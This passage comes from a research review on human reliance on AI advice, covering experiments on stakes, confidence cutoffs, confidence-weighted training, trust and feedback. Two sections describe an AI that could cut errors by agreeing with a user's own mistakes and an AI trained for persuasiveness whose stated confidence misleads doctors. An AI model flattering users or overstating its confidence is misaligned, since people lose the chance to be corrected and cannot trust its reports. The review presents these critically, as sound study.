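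Effort could rationally explain whatever difference remains. The rule b ≥ 1/2 takes the worker's belief as given, but forming an opinion about a loan takes time. The median worker spent 8.1 minutes on the whole task, or about 12 seconds per loan, and earned $15.90 an hour. Studying a loan closely enough to be right 10 percentage points more often gains 0.375 cents at low stakes and 0.75 cents at high stakes. At that wage, the gain is worth about 0.8 seconds of extra study at low stakes and 1.7 seconds at high stakes. Both amounts are tiny, but the incentive to think is twice as strong in the high-stakes group. The effort term in Bansal and colleagues' cutoff, λ/(1 + β), halves at high stakes for the same reason.

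Workers who study a loan for longer will often form a firmer opinion and overrule the AI more. The model can't account for this because it uses the same estimate of workers' own judgment at low and high stakes. The extra thought would show up in its results as lower belief in the AI and more weight on the worker's own view, which is what Wang and colleagues found. To distinguish the effect of extra thought from a real change in belief and weighting, researchers would need to record each worker's own opinion and thinking time at both levels of stakes.

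### Later experiments on stakes

Two more recent studies varied the stakes, with opposite results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three experiments with about 2,500 people in total, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while others had nothing to gain or lose. Everyone could also decline to answer.

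In two of these experiments, participants could choose whether to consult the AI. They consulted it less often when money was at stake, averaging 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the other. In the third, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14% when money was at stake. The advice was the same in both conditions, so participants must have overruled it more often with money at stake.

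This agrees with the 2022 result and fits the effort explanation, since accepting the AI's answer is easy and a reward makes it worth trying to remember the film. Some participants may also have looked the answer up elsewhere, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. The experiments also compared some stakes with none, and when nothing depends on being right, expected utility gives no reason to prefer a good answer to a bad one. They therefore don't test whether a larger penalty matters once a smaller one is in place.

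Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from computer-generated images, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and needed 90% accuracy to earn the full bonus of £4.50. The low-stakes group read that it was mild and needed 75% accuracy to earn the full bonus of £1.50. High-stakes participants took longer to make diagnoses with the AI, as the effort explanation predicts, yet they accepted more of its wrong suggestions.

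Johnson suggests that the task was hard enough to leave people unsure of their own answers, so under pressure they deferred to the AI. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. This pattern weakened or reversed at high stakes. If thinking longer mainly makes people realize how little they know, deferring more could be reasonable, though in this study more deference went with worse reliance on the AI.

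The study is weak evidence against the 2022 result. It was small, and both groups rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. The bonus also depended on overall accuracy, so no single mistake reduced it by a fixed amount. The story about the disease could also make a missed case seem worse than a false alarm, in which case accepting "healthy" and accepting "diseased" would have different cutoffs and the penalty would no longer cancel out.

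### Do people use a cutoff of one half?

Unlike these experiments, *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) measured both people's beliefs and the actions they then took. In October and November 2024, 149 professional loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience reviewed loan applications. For each one, they stated the probability of repayment and then approved or denied the loan. They earned 10 cents for approving a loan that the applicant had repaid on time or denying one that the applicant had not, so they should have approved whenever they thought repayment was more than 50% likely.

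Most specialists switched between approving and denying loans at an estimated risk of 50%, the cutoff that expected utility recommends, but their estimates were poor. When they could see the AI's full risk score, they made the right decision about 70% of the time, compared with 82% for an ideal decision-maker. The AI already had all the information in the application, and the specialists' own reading added nothing to its score. The best policy was therefore to follow the AI on every loan, but the specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions.

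Dreyfuss and Hoong raised specialists' accuracy to 74% by showing them only whether the AI's score was above or below 50, instead of the score itself. A specialist who would have dismissed a score of 51 as barely favourable now saw the same "yes" as for a score of 95 and was more likely to follow it.

One weakness is that specialists gave the probability and the decision on the same page, so some may have chosen a probability to match a decision they had already made. Dreyfuss and Hoong also paid for accurate probabilities, which should have discouraged this. The payoffs were the same throughout, so the experiment supports the cutoff of one half but doesn't test whether it holds when the stakes change.

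### Differences between people

The 2022 models describe an average worker, who may not resemble any real worker. Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, reanalysed the same loan data with a model that allows for several types of decision-maker. Each type forms its own judgment, averages it with the AI's confidence, and makes a graded choice by expected utility, without distorting probabilities. The types differ in how they judge loans, the penalty they perceive and their sensitivity to utility. The same person can behave like different types on different loans.

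Three types fitted the loan data best. The last column below applies the graded-choice formula from the 2022 experiment to their estimates.

| Share | Perceived penalty β | Sensitivity δ | Chance of accepting if b = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.44 | 3.24 | 72% |
| 38% | 0.52 | 4.73 | 81% |
| 33% | 0.66 | 7.25 | 92% |

In Lu and colleagues' model, people with a low perceived penalty accept the AI's advice more often than others when their belief in the AI is below 50%, and less often when it is above 50%. Lu and colleagues describe these people as more trusting because of the first part of this pattern. All three types have their tipping point at 50%, and they differ in how consistently they act on it. The perceived penalties are also hard to interpret because the model only allows values between 0 and 1, although more than half of the workers faced a penalty of 2.

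The mixed model correctly predicted 63% of loan decisions, compared with 61% for a model with distorted probabilities and 60% for a cutoff on the person's own confidence. A standard machine-learning method reached 65%, but the mixed model did best on the other two measures of fit. The mixed model differs from the other models in several ways, so its better results don't prove that the types are real. Still, plain expected utility again did at least as well as distorted probabilities.

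The loan specialists differed too, mainly in how much weight they gave the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated each specialist's habits from past decisions and predicted that 45% of the specialists would do better with a yes/no message that switched at a score of 30 or 70 instead of 50. They predicted that personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. When offered a choice of AI assistance, 69 of the 149 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes/no message and 35 chose no AI.

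A person's willingness to follow an AI can also change during a task. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports a 2023 experiment in which 245 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Decisions were scored as in the loan experiment, but participants didn't see the AI's confidence and learned after each of the 20 cases whether they had been right. In the paper's model, a person is always in one of three hidden states of trust, each with its own chance of accepting advice. This model predicted individual decisions better than a version of the 2022 utility model in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its recent record.

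High stakes made trust more stable in this experiment. People were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay at the same level of trust from one case to the next, and those with medium trust were slightly less likely to fall to low trust. If raising the penalty generally eroded trust in AI, we would expect trust to fall more often.

Trust, as defined in the model, may partly be a belief about how often the AI is right, which a rational person would also revise after feedback. Participants were less likely to lose trust after the AI had been right than after it had been wrong, as they should be if they were learning rationally. A correct prediction is equally good evidence of the AI's accuracy whether or not the person followed it, but in the fitted model it made a rise in trust slightly more likely only when the person had rejected it. That difference is hard to explain as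 rational learning.

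## A cutoff on the person's own confidence, and AI trained to fit it

The loan experiment showed that people weigh their own opinion as well as the AI's confidence. Mahmood and colleagues (2024) use a rule that depends only on self-confidence. A person keeps their own answer when their confidence in it, p, is above a cutoff t, and otherwise takes the AI's.

This rule assumes much less than the expected-utility cutoff does. It has no terms for rewards, penalties or effort, so it doesn't imply that the person is maximizing anything. p doesn't have to be calibrated either, so the rule works the same way for someone whose confidence is far above their accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues based it on earlier experiments in which people took an AI's advice more often when they were less sure of their own judgment.

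A rational person could still follow the rule. Suppose the loan officer knows that the AI is right 75% of the time but can't see its confidence for a particular file. If her own confidence is calibrated and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her best cutoff is 75%.

### Do people follow the AI more when they are unsure?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with eight answer options each. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI disagreed with them 206 times. When it did, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest level and 36% of the time if it was at the highest. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%.

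The decline is in the direction the rule predicts, but it is gradual. A group of people with different sharp cutoffs would also produce a gradual decline, so that alone doesn't disprove the rule. The 36% is harder to reconcile with it, because anyone whose cutoff is above the top of the scale should switch every time, and anyone whose cutoff is below the top level should never switch at that level. But a five-point scale is too coarse to show whether the rule holds, since a person's cutoff could lie within the top level.

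The students' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their confidence 3.66 out of 5 on average before seeing the AI's answer, but only 37% of their answers were right.

People seem to follow an AI most readily when they have no answer of their own or aren't confident in the one they have. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams in this position adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time.

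### Why training should favour the cases where people are unsure

Standard training counts every case equally. If users take the AI's answer only when they are unsure, its mistakes on other cases do no harm. A developer who knew a user's cutoff t could therefore train the AI only on cases where the user's confidence p is at or below t.

Developers rarely know the cutoff, and it may vary between people or over time. Mahmood and colleagues treat it as a random draw. Let F(p) be the probability that the cutoff lies below p. On a case where the user's self-confidence is p, the user keeps their own answer with probability F(p) and takes the AI's with probability 1 − F(p). The expected loss on that case is

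F(p) × (loss from the user's answer) + (1 − F(p)) × (loss from the AI's answer).

Training the AI can't change the first term, because it depends only on the user. The best AI therefore minimizes the sum of the second term over all the cases, which means giving each case the weight

w = 1 − F(p).

If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, F(p) is p and the weight is 1 − p. A file on which the officer is 70% sure gets a weight of 0.3, and one on which she is 95% sure gets 0.05, so the AI's mistakes on the first count six times as much. If the developer knows that cutoffs are spread evenly between 80% and 90%, the 70% file gets a weight of 1, a file at 85% gets 0.5 and the 95% file gets 0.

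The weights matter only if the AI can't get everything right, because they affect which cases it gets wrong. The derivation assumes that the user's cutoff stays the same whatever the AI is like, but a rational user's cutoff would change with the AI's accuracy.

Mahmood and colleagues first tried the method on simulated college admissions, with officers who were right about 90% of privileged applicants and 60% of underprivileged ones. Weights based on the true distribution of cutoffs gave the largest gain in accuracy for each of the five distributions tested. Weights based on a wrong distribution usually helped too, though not when most real cutoffs were either very low or very high. The simple weight 1 − p was a reasonable default.

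Retraining helped most when the standard AI was good at the same cases as the person, and changed little when the two already had different strengths.

In another simulation, the officers' confidence didn't match their accuracy. Weighting cases by confidence worked better than weighting them by accuracy, because people decide whether to take advice by how sure they feel. The method therefore adapts to overconfidence without correcting it. If an officer is right about only 60% of self-employed applicants but feels 95% sure, the training gives those files little weight, and the AI may get worse at the files on which she makes the most mistakes.

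### The experiment with objects and dogs

In their 2024 paper, Mahmood and colleagues also tested the method on 130 workers from Mechanical Turk. Each worker classified 18 images from a set of 300 with help from an AI. Half of the set showed easily recognized objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, and half showed dogs of five breeds that are hard to tell apart. Some workers had a standard AI and the others had one retrained with the weight 1 − p.

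To estimate p, the researchers had 206 other people classify 500 images without help, collecting about nine answers per image. They measured self-confidence as the share of people who chose the most common answer, then trained a network to predict this share for other images.

Workers were right 68% of the time with the standard AI and 75% with the retrained one, although the retrained AI was less accurate on its own. The table also splits the images at the median of predicted self-confidence.

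| Images | Standard AI alone | Retrained AI alone | People with standard AI | People with retrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| High self-confidence | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Low self-confidence | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

Retraining made the AI better at the images people find hard and much worse at the easy ones. The improvement helped people, and the decline didn't seem to hurt them. This is good evidence that the most accurate AI isn't always the best adviser, a possibility Bansal and colleagues had raised using only simulated users.

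The result on easy images is puzzling. If people ignore the AI when they are sure, they should do equally well with either AI, yet they did slightly better with the one that was wrong more often. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the retrained AI helped with objects that are hard to recognize. But people's accuracy also rose on the high-confidence images, where the retrained AI was 21 percentage points worse. Perhaps people become more careful when they see an AI make mistakes like calling a golf ball a church.

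The gain on objects may also be due to chance. Mahmood and colleagues call it insignificant in their text but mark it as significant at the 0.1% level in their results table. A rough calculation suggests the text is right. If each group gave half of the 1,144 answers on objects and the two AIs were equally helpful, a gap as large as the one between 82% and 86% would arise by chance about one time in 15. The evidence for a gap on high-confidence images is about as weak, but the evidence for the overall gain of seven points is much stronger.

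The experiment tested the training method but not the rule behind it. The researchers estimated self-confidence from agreement among other people, so they couldn't check whether any worker switched to the AI's answer below a particular level of confidence. Any model in which people use advice more on hard images would also predict that the retrained AI helps. Agreement is a rough measure of confidence, too. As the researchers note, people can agree on a wrong answer. Agreement among others also can't identify a dog breeder who is sure of an image that divides everyone else.

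The results do show that workers didn't simply take the AI's answer on every hard image. Those with the retrained AI were right on 65% of the low-confidence images, but they would have matched the AI's 70% if they had always taken its answer.

Mahmood and colleagues also stopped training both AIs early, at about the accuracy of an unaided person, because a fully trained AI would have been so accurate that people could have added little. The method is therefore most useful where AI still makes many mistakes and people make different ones. Even with training stopped early, the standard AI alone was right 73% of the time, which is better than people did with its help and only two percentage points below the best team.

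### When contradiction costs the AI its influence

An AI retrained in this way will often contradict people on cases where they feel sure. The 2024 model assumes that this has no effect on whether they listen to it elsewhere. Amin and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. In their model, people still keep their own answer when p is above t. At or below t, they follow the AI only with probability r, and

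r = 1 − d,

where d is the share of high-confidence cases on which the AI contradicts them. An AI that contradicts the officer on 40% of the files she feels sure about will be followed on only 60% of the others.

Let e be her error rate on the files she is unsure about, and m the AI's error rate on the same files. She makes the AI's errors when she follows it and her own when she doesn't, so the team's error rate on these files is

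(1 − d)m + de = m + d(e − m).

The last term is the cost of lost trust. It grows with the number of contradictions and with the AI's advantage over her.

Suppose the officer has 400 files and feels sure about half of them. She is right on 90% of those and on 60% of the rest. Her bank can choose between two AIs.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where she is unsure | 80% | 75% |
| Contradicts her where she is sure | 40% | 10% |
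| Chance she follows it where she is unsure | 60% | 90% |
| Errors on the 200 files where she is unsure | 56 | 53 |
| Errors on the 200 files where she is sure | 20 | 20 |
| Total errors | 76 | 73 |

With AI A, she follows the advice on 120 of the uncertain files and gets 24 of them wrong. She decides the other 80 herself and gets 32 wrong. AI B is less accurate on the files where she needs help, but she makes fewer mistakes with it because she follows it more often. Under the 2024 rule, she would follow either AI on every uncertain file, and AI A would be the better choice, with 60 errors in total against 70 with AI B.

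Some loss of trust is reasonable. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an AI that contradicts her on 40% of the files she feels sure about is right on only about 62.5% of them. But if she assumes it is equally accurate on the uncertain files, she should still follow it on all of them, because she is right on only 60% of those by herself. Following it 60% of the time isn't the best response to that belief, so the model is better read as a description of habit than as a rational policy.

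In the model, an AI can also reduce total errors by flattering the officer. An AI that was right on every file she feels sure about would contradict her on the 20 she gets wrong, and that alone is enough for AI B to reach 10%. If it repeated those 20 mistakes instead, she would follow it on every uncertain file, and total errors would fall from 73 to 70. Repeating her mistakes adds no errors in the model because she never changes her mind when she feels sure. Cohen and colleagues found that real people sometimes do, and they would lose the chance to be corrected.

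Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single AI can't be best both at agreeing with people when they are sure and at being right when they aren't. They propose training one AI for each purpose and showing the user the answer from the more confident one. This avoids measuring the user's confidence on each case.

They tested the idea with simulated people on the same kind of object and dog images. They generated human answers from the error patterns in the earlier pilot data, drew each cutoff at random between 60% and 80%, and used their own formula to decide when the simulated person followed the AI. Without AI, the simulated people were right 65% of the time.

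| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree where people are sure | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for the whole team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| The two specialists combined | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the best single AI, or about six and four percentage points. People did worse with the AI trained only to agree with them than they did alone, because they trusted it and it was poor at the hard images.

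The simulation can't show that real people lose trust this way, because the researchers built that behaviour into it. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from trust. The combined AI was right 83% of the time on its own, 13 points more than the standard AI, so it would probably have helped even people who ignored past contradictions. A fairer test would compare it with a single AI of the same accuracy. People who followed the combined AI on every image would also have done better than the simulated team.

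### Estimating acceptance from past decisions

Instead of assuming a cutoff, a developer can estimate how likely a particular person is to accept advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose recording a person's decisions in a trial period and fitting a machine-learning model to them. For each disagreement, the fitted model takes the person's confidence p and the AI's confidence q and gives a probability of acceptance. The expected loss from a piece of advice is then

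The expected total loss is (chance of acceptance) × (loss from the AI's answer) + (chance of rejection) × (loss from the person's answer) + (cost of settling the disagreement).

The last term covers the time an expert spends reconsidering a case. The AI gives advice only if this sum is lower than the expected loss from saying nothing.

Including q matters when a person is always sure. In one simulation, a doctor diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women but is 97.5% confident about every patient. Weighting by 1 − p gives every patient the same weight, which is the same as standard training. A fitted model can allow for the possibility that the doctor will accept advice if the AI is confident enough. Wolczynski and colleagues trained an AI this way, and 65% of its advice was about women, although most patients were men. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept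 this AI's advice about women as a standard AI's.

Training an AI to be persuasive has risks, even if its confidence figures are calculated honestly. In a second simulation, missing a case of heart disease carried three times the penalty of a false alarm. When the trained AI contradicted the doctor, it reported an average confidence of 87% but was right only 35% of the time. The total penalty still fell, because the AI caught many cases the doctor had missed, but the number of errors rose by 18%. The 87% measured how often the AI's rules had been right for all the patients they covered, including those on whom the doctor would have agreed, so a doctor who read it as the chance that the AI was right in a disagreement would be badly misled.

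The doctors in these simulations accepted advice according to a formula from the 2022 loan experiment, with settings that Wolczynski and colleagues chose. The fitted model therefore had to recover a pattern the researchers had built in, which is easier than predicting real doctors. When the researchers added errors to the model's estimates, the benefits shrank, but the AI still avoided most of the harm that other AIs caused.

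A fitted model may have only a modest advantage with real people. When Lu and colleagues reanalysed the loan decisions, a standard machine-learning method predicted choices only a little better than a cutoff on self-confidence did.

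## Image classification and quiz teams: reliance close to the best policy

Some of the best evidence that people use AI advice well comes from recognising everyday objects, a task most people are already good at. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to classify photographs distorted with visual noise, in some cases until people could do little better than guess. Workers chose among 16 categories, such as chair, clock and bear, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Each worker got advice from one of three AI classifiers, which shaded the options it thought likely in darker green. Classifier A was less accurate than the average person, B was about as accurate and C was more accurate. Nobody told the workers how good their classifier was, but they saw the right answer after every picture.

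### Inferring when people take advice

In the main experiment, 60 workers each saw 256 pictures, 192 of them with the AI's advice already on the screen. Tejeda and colleagues used the 64 pictures that each worker classified without advice to estimate every worker's skill and every picture's difficulty. From these estimates, they calculated a, the chance that a particular worker would have classified a particular picture correctly alone. They estimated the worker's unaided confidence in the same way.

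Let r be the chance that a worker switches to the AI's answer when the two disagree. If the AI is right, the worker ends up with its answer with probability

a + (1 − a)r.

The first term covers workers who would have been right anyway, and the second covers those who would have been wrong but switched. Suppose workers get a picture right 60% of the time alone and 80% when the AI suggests the correct answer. The extra 20 points must come from the 40% who would have been wrong, so half of them switched and r is 0.5. For wrong advice, the formula also accounts for workers who would have made the same mistake as the AI on their own.

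r is a reliance level, and the model estimates it separately for each combination of three levels of self-confidence and four levels of AI confidence. It doesn't assume that anyone has a cutoff. Workers switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was sure, and when they had a more accurate classifier. A cutoff on the AI's confidence alone, or on self-confidence alone, therefore doesn't describe them.

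The consistent trend in r is less informative than it looks because the model, to stabilize the estimates, allows r to move in only one direction as self-confidence rises. A second experiment, described below, found the same effect of self-confidence by counting actual switches.

### How close people came to the best policy

Tejeda and colleagues then asked how well the workers could have done with the same advice. They held the workers' unaided accuracy and confidence fixed and searched by computer for the values of r that gave the most correct answers. In the best policy, r was always 0 or 1, so a worker would either always or never take the advice for a given combination of confidence levels.

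The reason is the same as in the delegation model of Huang and colleagues, where expected utility was linear in the share of cases handed over. Suppose that when an unsure worker and a sure AI disagree, the AI is right 60% of the time and the worker 20%. Both can be wrong because there are 16 categories. If the worker takes the advice in a share r of these cases, their accuracy is 0.2 + 0.4r, which is highest when r is 1. A worker who takes it 80% of the time is right in 52% of these cases instead of 60%. The best policy is a threshold rule that depends on both p and q.

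The average worker's policy ranked above 97% of policies with randomly drawn values of r for classifier A, 87% for B and 92% for C. These percentages are ranks, not shares of the best possible accuracy. Many of the random policies would ignore a sure AI when the worker is unsure and follow an unsure AI when the worker is sure, so beating most of them takes little more than common sense.

Classifier A gives the most convincing evidence. It was less accurate than the workers, yet workers with its advice did better than workers without it, so they must have followed it selectively. With B and C, workers were about as accurate as the AI alone, so they could have done about as well by copying every answer. Workers also took more advice from C than from B, whereas the best policy was to take more from B. Tejeda and colleagues attribute this to differences in the groups of workers and in the classifiers'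 calibration.

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) used a more demanding benchmark with 132 workers on the same kind of task. The benchmark counts a picture as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right, so only someone who always knew which to believe could reach it. Workers came close with all three classifiers. The paper also reports no automation bias, but it defines the bias as choosing the AI's answer every time, so someone who followed the AI far too often, but not always, would not count as biased.

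### Advice shown at once or after a first answer

In their second experiment, Tejeda and colleagues had 75 other workers classify each picture alone, then see the AI's advice and answer again, so that each switch could be observed directly. Workers switched to the AI's answer more often when they were unsure and when the AI was confident. This matched the pattern the model had inferred, although the rates were not identical. The match is good support for the model, because its inferences were about people who had not given a first answer.

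Accuracy was also similar in the two designs. With classifiers A, B and C, workers were right 57%, 62% and 68% of the time when they saw the advice immediately, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they saw it after giving a first answer. If workers had anchored strongly on their first answers, they should have made worse use of the advice in the second design. But with only 20 to 25 workers per classifier in each design, the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

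The order of judgment and advice may matter more when people find it harder to judge their own answers. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who judged first felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake, but they showed no such increase when they rightly gave up a wrong answer. The paper concludes that people treat advice with considerable scepticism when it contradicts an opinion they have already formed.

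### What happens when the AI hides its confidence

A person who can't see q has to rely on a general impression of how good the AI is. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested the effect of hiding q in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. Of 135 workers, 66 saw the shaded options and 69 saw only the AI's top choice, in a fixed colour. All answered alone first and got feedback at the end.

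| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| C (best) | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Seeing the best classifier's confidence made workers follow it less and do better. The researchers suggest that workers who were sure of their own answers could now keep them when the AI was unsure. The worst classifier's confidence was the least well calibrated of the three, and seeing it made workers follow that classifier more and do worse. It would have misled workers who treated the shading as a guide to accuracy.

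The experiment can't separate poor calibration from poor accuracy, because classifier A had both. The shading also revealed the AI's second and third choices, which may have changed some answers by itself. Still, the result counts against the view that feedback soon corrects all mistakes in reliance, because classifier A's confidence hurt these workers' performance even though they saw 192 right answers.

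### How feedback moves a cutoff

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI if the task is simple enough. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people completed 50 rounds in which an AI stated which colour of moving dots was more common and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then saw the answer, and earned one cent for each correct judgment. The two colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

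The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy. The best confidence cutoff for adopting advice was 50% for the standard AI, 75% for an overconfident one and 25% for an underconfident one. A fourth AI was right more often when it reported low confidence.

| AI | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
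| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer would have reached 97%. Nobody told participants where the best cutoff was, and they didn't need to work it out from payoffs. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a rule that only corrects errors of prediction. Let v be a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right when it reports q. On a scale of log odds (the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%), the model is

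log odds of v = g + s × log odds of q,

where g is the person's general trust in the AI and s is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each round, the person compares v with what happened, counted as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. g then moves by a fraction of the difference. s moves by a fraction of the difference multiplied by the log odds of q.

The average participant started with g at 0.60 and s at 0.69. They treated an AI reporting 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right, and their tipping point, the reported confidence at which v is 50%, was about 30%. If the AI reports 50% and is wrong, the error is −0.65. If the person corrects a fifth of that error, g falls to 0.47 and the tipping point rises to about 34%. If the AI is right instead, the tipping point falls to about 27%. An overconfident AI is nearly always wrong when it reports 50%, so the rises outnumber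 the falls and the tipping point climbs towards 75%.

The person ends up near the cutoff that maximizes expected utility without calculating utility. This works because wrongly trusting the AI and wrongly doubting it are equally bad, so the best cutoff is the point where the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. If wrongly trusting it were three times as bad as wrongly doubting it, someone who had learned only to predict the AI's accuracy would still need a higher cutoff.

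With the standard AI, participants went from accepting 72% of its right answers to 90%, and from accepting 48% of its wrong answers to 18%. A change of cutoff alone would have moved both figures in the same direction, so participants also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which in the model comes from a larger s. With the reversed AI, 44% of people never learned to do much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Shifting a cutoff seems to be much easier than discovering that the rule is reversed.

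Learning of this kind depends on feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports no overall learning in an experiment where people received AI recommendations but no feedback.

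The people who followed a consistently wrong chatbot may not have been over-relying on it. Students in an earlier test had answered only 47% of the two-option questions correctly, so participants had little besides the chatbot's arguments to judge it by.

In many real decisions, people get feedback only some of the time. A loan officer who refuses an application on the AI's advice never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so she can learn that the AI is too generous but hardly ever that it is too strict.

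### Quiz teams choosing between two AIs

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studies how quiz teams use language models to answer open questions. It covers two tournaments, apparently held in June 2025, with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round or game, teams picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw both AIs' answers, with confidence figures and explanations, and gave a final answer.

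The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time, and a perfect choice between them 77.6%, so the teams did well at combining their own knowledge with the AIs'.

In the tournaments, the AI was right 73.4% of the time when a team had no answer or wasn't confident, which was about half of all cases. This figure mostly measures the AI's accuracy, since the teams nearly always adopted an AI answer in those cases. Teams lost no points for a wrong bonus answer, so a team with nothing better to offer should have taken the AI's answer however unreliable it was.

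Teams seemed to learn which AI to trust when the two AIs disagreed. The share of these cases in which they picked the right AI answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. The paper doesn't make clear which questions this covers, but they are probably the hardest ones, because it reports an overall success rate of 83.3% at picking the right AI answer. Learning may not explain the whole rise, because each game had its own theme and the tournaments ended in knockout rounds, which left fewer of the weaker teams in the later games.

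The teams' choices hardly fit a cutoff on q. They mostly looked at whether the two AIs agreed, or used what they knew about the subject, and they cited the AIs' confidence as the reason for only about 2% of their revisions. Relying so little on confidence was wise, because the choices they did base on it were right only 52% of the time.

The paper counts individual mistakes instead of comparing teams with a rational decision-maker. By that count, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and failed to take up a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time. The second figure rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right. The paper calls this confirmation bias, but it rests on just 31 cases. There were at least 183 cases in which the AIs disagreed and one of them confirmed a *right* answer from the team. So when a team and one AI stood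 against the other AI, and one side was right, it was the team's side about 85% of the time. Sticking with a confirmed answer was a good policy that sometimes failed. (The ratio is approximate, since the paper's categories add up to more than the 1,440 answers it reports.)

Teams also had to decide how far to trust an AI before seeing its answer. In another part of the game, an AI could interrupt a question to answer it unless its team had muted it, gaining 10 points if it was right and losing 5 if it was wrong. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and together the eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Most muting came later than it would have with perfect foresight, but a team has to see an AI make mistakes before it has a reason to mute it.

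### Why these tasks suit people

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that workers did well in the image task because they were experts at recognising objects and knew when they couldn't identify one. Having to state their confidence may also have made them think again. People are often much worse at judging their own answers, as Cohen and colleagues found with visual puzzles. Data pooled from many experiments suggest that people are generally poor at telling good advice from bad.

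Looking at a picture takes a moment, so the effort term λ was close to zero, and the most accurate policy also had the highest expected utility. The two policies can differ when checking a case takes longer, as with a long loan file. The workers also saw hundreds of similar pictures with an AI that often made mistakes. Someone whose AI errs once in 50 cases would need months to see as many errors as these workers saw in one session.

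The stakes were also low. Participants in the dots experiment could earn at most 50 cents in bonuses, and the best quiz teams won $150 in gift cards. Nobody had to explain a mistake to an employer or a patient. The experiments show that people can come close to the best policy when they know their own abilities and get prompt feedback, but they give little evidence of how often people have those conditions at work.

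### When people take only part of the advice

People choosing one of 16 categories can't partly follow the AI's advice, but much other advice can be edited. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one version, an AI adviser drafted offers on request. Players sent 70.6% of these offers unchanged and modified the rest. About half of the changes made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger.

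Suppose the AI suggests giving seven red chips for three green ones, and the player offers five red for three green. A threshold model has to count this as either accepting or rejecting the advice, and both are misleading. Counting it as rejecting understates the player's reliance, because most of the offer came from the AI, while counting it as accepting ignores the player's own judgment in lowering the offer.

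Zhu and colleagues argue that players diluted good advice by editing it. Trades that began with the adviser created more value for the two traders than trades players devised alone (3.20 points against 2.68). But this compares using the adviser with not using it, so it can't show that the edits did harm. The researchers also chose not to tell players that the AI was better at the game than most people. A player who doesn't know how good the advice is has some reason to try a smaller trade.

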